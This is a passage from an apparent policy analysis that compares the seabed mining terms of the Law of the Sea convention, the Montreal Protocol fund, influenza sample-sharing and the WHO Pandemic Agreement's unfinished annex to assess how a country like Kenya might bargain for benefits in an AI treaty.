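Between 1973 and 1982, more than 150 governments negotiated a convention covering almost every use of the sea. They all wanted agreed rules on where ships could pass and how far a coastal state's rights extended. Poorer countries also wanted a share of the deep seabed, where companies hoped to mine nickel, copper and cobalt. The UN General Assembly had declared this area the common heritage of mankind in 1970, before anyone had mined it commercially. Defenders of the leverage argument recommend making claims this early, before anyone is profiting.

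Under the 1982 text, a company that wanted to mine would have to identify two sites of equal value and leave one for a new International Seabed Authority. The Authority would have its own mining company, the Enterprise. Member states would lend the Enterprise half the cost of its first mine without interest and guarantee loans for the rest. Private miners would have to sell it their technology on fair commercial terms. Limits on seabed production would protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

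Poor countries had most of the votes on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but most of the money and machinery needed to mine the seabed belonged to the United States and its allies. The Reagan administration objected to the mining terms and voted against the convention, which passed by 130 votes to 4. In 1983 it announced that it would follow the navigation rules anyway, and claimed a 200-mile economic zone. Bundling the mining terms with the rest of the convention put little pressure on the United States, because it could enjoy many of the convention's benefits without accepting those terms.

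Britain and West Germany also stayed out. By late 1993 the convention had the 60 ratifications it needed, almost all from developing countries, and was about to come into force without the countries best able to pay for it. In July 1994 governments rewrote the mining terms, removing the production limits, the compulsory sale of technology and the duty to fund the Enterprise. Most industrial countries then joined, but the United States did not, even though the changes met most of its objections.

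Poor countries lost less than it seems, because metal prices had fallen and the expected mining boom hadn't come. By early 2025 nobody had started commercial mining on the international seabed, so the Authority had no mining profits to share. That April, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under American law, which would bypass the Authority.

Kenya did much better from another part of the convention. In 1972 it had proposed that coastal states should control the fish and minerals within 200 nautical miles of their shores, and this became central to the convention. Policing the zone is expensive, but Kenya can sell fishing licences there without waiting for another government to send it money, and a foreign parliament can't cancel the benefit by cutting a budget.

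### The ozone layer: small payments before the duties began

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in fridges and spray cans. CFCs damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The treaty gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply but did not promise them a specific sum of money. It came into force in 1989 without China or India.

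China and India had more than a third of the world's people, and many of them were about to buy their first fridge. If those fridges had used CFCs, they could have undone much of what other countries achieved. Both countries wanted money and technology before they joined. In response, the treaty's members agreed in London in June 1990 to create a fund to pay the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. It would have $160 million for its first three years, and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

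The American government had at first refused to provide new money, partly because it feared setting a precedent for climate change, but it changed its mind within weeks. The members also stated in the protocol that the fund would not determine arrangements for other environmental problems, which made it easier to accept. The fund cost the donors a combined $80 million a year, which was small compared with the cost of the skin cancer and other harm that the protocol would prevent.

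The Montreal Protocol's fund for developing countries began work in 1991, eight years before those countries faced their first limit, a freeze on their use of CFCs. Donors refill the fund every three years. If a developing country can't comply because the help is inadequate, it can formally notify the other members, who must consider its case before starting proceedings against it. Donors know that if they stop paying, developing countries may make fewer cuts.

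Donors have since contributed more than $4 billion. Developing countries ended nearly all production and use of CFCs by 2010, and the ozone layer is recovering.

But the fund paid countries only for the extra costs of protecting the ozone layer. It didn't give them a share of what chemical companies earned from the substitutes. The equivalent for Kenya would be money for inspectors and compensation for a data centre it turned away, which is much less than a share of AI profits.

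The Montreal Protocol is also some of the best evidence for the survival-first view. Its members put safety rules into force first and agreed on funding later, and the delay did not prevent a good bargain. This worked because China and India kept their leverage. They were still outside the protocol in 1990, and the ozone layer was still as hard to protect without them as it had been in 1987.

### Influenza: withholding the samples

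For decades, countries sent samples of influenza viruses to a network of laboratories run by the World Health Organization (WHO). Researchers used the samples to track dangerous strains and prepare vaccines. In early 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1, a bird flu that was killing people there, after learning that a company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. The Indonesian government objected that Indonesians were supplying the virus for free but might not be able to afford the vaccine.

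Indonesia had less money and technology than the vaccine makers, but it had H5N1 samples they needed and couldn't easily get elsewhere. Its refusal to share them also put everyone at risk, including Indonesians, because scientists had less warning of changes in the virus. If H5N1 had begun spreading easily between people in those years, the refusal might have been disastrous.

Reaching an agreement took four years. In May 2011 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states make decisions, adopted a single framework for sharing both influenza viruses and the benefits from them. A vaccine maker that gets samples through the network has to sign a contract with WHO and choose at least two commitments from a list. For example, it might donate at least 10 per cent of the vaccine it makes during a pandemic and sell WHO another 10 per cent at affordable prices. Companies that use the network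 also pay half its running costs between them, and their half came to about $28 million a year.

The contracts are legally binding, although the framework isn't a treaty. Companies have paid their yearly contributions, which help poorer countries detect and prepare for outbreaks. Nobody knows whether the companies would hand over the vaccines on time, because there hasn't been an influenza pandemic since 2011.

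Technology soon weakened the kind of leverage Indonesia had used. In 2013 Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of a new bird flu, H7N9, and researchers in the United States used it to make a virus for vaccine development before any physical samples arrived. The 2011 framework tied its contracts to physical samples, so a country that shares only a sequence may give companies much of what they need without triggering a contract. Under the leverage argument, something similar would happen with AI on a larger scale, although in this case countries could still ask for new rules afterward.

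### The Pandemic Agreement: a treaty waiting for its annex

They asked for those rules after COVID-19, when many poor countries had waited for doses from the vaccine-sharing scheme COVAX. In December 2021, governments decided to negotiate an agreement on preventing and responding to pandemics. *The Pandemic Agreement is Adopted* (Greenup and Morich, 2025) reports that governments finished the main text in April 2025, after a session of more than 24 hours and a compromise on sharing technology. A committee approved the agreement the following month by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the World Health Assembly adopted it on 20 May.

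The agreement sets out a system for sharing pathogen samples and their genetic sequences. Under Article 12 ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025), each participating manufacturer must aim to make 20 per cent of its vaccines, tests and treatments available to WHO as it produces them during a pandemic emergency. At least 10 per cent of production must be donated, and WHO can buy the rest of the 20 per cent at affordable prices. A company making 50 million doses a month would therefore offer up to 10 million, including at least 5 million free. WHO would distribute them according to risk and need.

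A promised share of current production lets poor countries receive some of the supply as it is made. A similar promise about AI could help Kenyan hospitals if a cyberattack made computing power scarce.

Negotiators left most of the remaining details for an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). In the resolution adopting the agreement, WHO (2025) noted that countries could sign the agreement only after the Assembly had adopted the annex. It told a working group to submit the annex in May 2026, but the group couldn't finish by then. On 22 May the Assembly gave the group another year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). The Assembly could have held a special session in late 2026 if the group had finished early, but in July negotiators already thought this unlikely.

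Buder describes two competing plans. The African countries want each country to keep control of its samples and raw genetic data, and to release them through a WHO-coordinated network under binding terms. The European Union wants to build on existing laboratories and databases and make access more flexible. Both plans include a network of laboratories, identifiers for tracing each sample, and binding contracts. They differ mainly on when a user takes on duties and how much countries should settle before they share anything.

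More than 80 countries proposed standard contracts in December 2025. The EU and other rich countries replied that imposing full duties at the earliest stage of research could slow that research, burden small companies and encourage people to avoid the system. They may be right about research, but if a company owes nothing until it sells a vaccine, the country that supplied the virus will have to enforce its claim when the company already has what it needs.

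When the group's ninth meeting ended on 13 November 2026, countries still aimed to finish in time for the Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that three more rounds are due in January, February and March. In December 2026 the annex is therefore still unfinished, and the agreement is not yet open for signature. Once it is, 60 countries will have to ratify it before it comes into force, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025). Greenup and Morich think this could take years.

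Ramakrishnan (2026), writing for an advocacy group that supports developing countries, reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that delegations saw no reason to rush because so much was at stake. Fearon's 1998 model predicts this sort of delay when an agreement will last a long time and waiting does little harm each year. Waiting would suddenly become more harmful if another pandemic began.

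### What a framework with a later annex can do

Postponing the annex let governments settle the main text while they still remembered COVID-19. The 20 per cent figure is now in that text, so a country that wanted a lower one would have to reopen the text. Poor countries also kept their bargaining power, because rich ones can't bring the agreement's duties on surveillance and prevention into force without an annex on benefits. As a second safeguard, Article 12 requires every part of the sharing system to start operating at the same time.

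The drawback is that none of the agreement is binding yet. If a pandemic began before it came into force, the Assembly's resolution would only urge governments to act voluntarily. The older International Health Regulations would still bind them. Governments strengthened those regulations in a parallel negotiation in 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025 for every country that hadn't rejected them. Separating the less disputed rules therefore got some of the safety measures into force sooner.

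The ozone negotiators used a looser version of the same model. In 1985 they agreed on the Vienna Convention, which organised research and cooperation but required no cuts in CFCs. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987 and the fund in 1990. Each step could come into force without waiting for the next, so protection began sooner, but nothing guaranteed that the funding would follow.

Under an AI treaty of the looser kind, Kenya could end up policing data centres while it waited for a protocol on access to AI models. Under the stricter kind, Kenya wouldn't have to start policing until the annex on access was finished, but the frontier states' duties would be delayed too. The delay protects Kenya only if the frontier states want the agreement enough to finish the annex.

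### Which demands succeeded

The table compares the five cases. The times run from the start of formal negotiations or, for influenza, from Indonesia's refusal.

| | Nuclear weapons | Seabed | Ozone layer | Influenza | Pandemic Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common interest | Fewer nuclear-armed states | Agreed rules for the oceans | Less ultraviolet radiation | Early warning and vaccines | Preventing and controlling pandemics |
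| Distributive demand | Peaceful technology and disarmament | Mining profits and technology | Money and technology for replacing CFCs | Vaccines and money in return for samples | Medicines, money and technology in return for samples and sequences |
| Who had leverage, and when | States able to build a bomb, before signing; other members, briefly, in 1995 | Rich states with money and machinery, throughout | China and India, until they joined | Indonesia, while researchers needed its samples | Countries with new pathogens, especially before the annex is agreed |
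| Bundled or postponed | Bundled, but with no amounts or deadlines | Bundled in detail, then weakened | Postponed, then added in 1990 | Bundled | Main terms bundled, details postponed |
| Time to agree | About 3 years; extended 27 years later | 9 years, plus 12 until the revision | 9 months, plus 3 years until the fund | 4 years | 3½ years; annex unfinished after 17 months |
| Delivered by late 2026 | Some technology; incomplete disarmament | Coastal zones, but no shared mining profits | More than $4 billion and an end to nearly all CFCs | Yearly payments; vaccine promises untested | Nothing yet |

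The demands that succeeded were mostly for limited amounts that others could pay soon. Donors to the ozone fund knew what the first three years would cost, and vaccine makers knew their yearly bill. Seabed miners, by contrast, faced compulsory sales of technology and payments to a competitor, under rules that later members could change. The disarmament promise specified no amount or deadline, and the nuclear powers could always argue that the time wasn't right.

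But the successful countries also had more leverage, so the size of their demands may not explain the result. China and India could have undermined the ozone agreement, and Indonesia had viruses that researchers needed. In the seabed talks, poor countries had votes but little that a mining company needed. If they had asked for a small yearly payment, the United States might still have refused, because it could follow the rules it liked and ignore the rest. Five cases aren't enough to separate the effect of a modest demand from that of a strong bargaining position.

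Together, these cases suggest that Kenya would have a better chance of getting three years of hospital access than a permanent share of profits, and that it should get its payment before taking on costly duties. Neither approach would help much if the frontier states didn't need Kenya's cooperation, and none of these cases shows a country with no leverage obtaining a large share by asking early. The seabed claim is the clearest attempt, and it failed even though governments had written detailed terms years before there were any profits.

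The cases give mixed evidence on whether bundling delays safety. Disputes over benefits have clearly delayed the Pandemic Agreement. The seabed terms kept industrial countries out of the Law of the Sea convention for more than a decade, although many of them followed its navigation rules in the meantime. But the nuclear treaty took only about three years, even with its promises included, perhaps because they were so vague that nobody expected keeping them to require much. In the ozone agreement, adding money brought in countries that the agreement needed, so the bundle probably made people safer.

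### Why AI may be different

These are only five cases, and anyone who already knows the outcomes can easily choose cases that fit an argument. A fairer test would include every treaty on a shared danger, with or without distributive terms, as well as talks that collapsed before producing a text. It would also need to estimate what would have happened without the bundle. Nobody knows whether India would have joined the ozone agreement for half the money, or whether West Germany would have signed the NPT without a time limit.

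The cases also influenced one another. Negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement could draw on the influenza framework, and the 10 per cent donation appears in both. A flaw in that design could make both fail, so the two agreements shouldn't count as fully independent evidence.

Some of these bargains were also easier than a bargain over AI would be. Few companies made CFCs, and they found affordable substitutes fairly quickly. Governments lost no military advantage by giving up CFCs, but they might lose a great deal of it by giving up their most powerful AI. So the nuclear treaty is probably a better guide to how the United States and China would bargain over AI, and the ozone fund a better guide to paying poorer countries for the costs of inspections.

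The technologies also changed slowly compared with AI. The influenza dispute took four years to settle, and governments could still use most of what they had learned at the start. Someone who began negotiating over AI in late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and finished four years later would have had to rewrite the technical terms many times. Terms that set percentages and yearly payments would have stayed usable longer than a list of models.

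The most important difference from AI is that in most of these cases, countries that waited could try again. China and India stayed outside the ozone agreement until they got better terms, and countries will still have new pathogens to share long after the most recent outbreak. Non-nuclear states lost much of their leverage in 1995, when they gave up any future vote on extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they kept the right to withdraw. If AI replaces what a country supplies, that country may not get another chance. Ukraine was closer to that position when it gave up its nuclear warheads under the Budapest Memorandum, because it couldn't get them back when Russia broke its promise.
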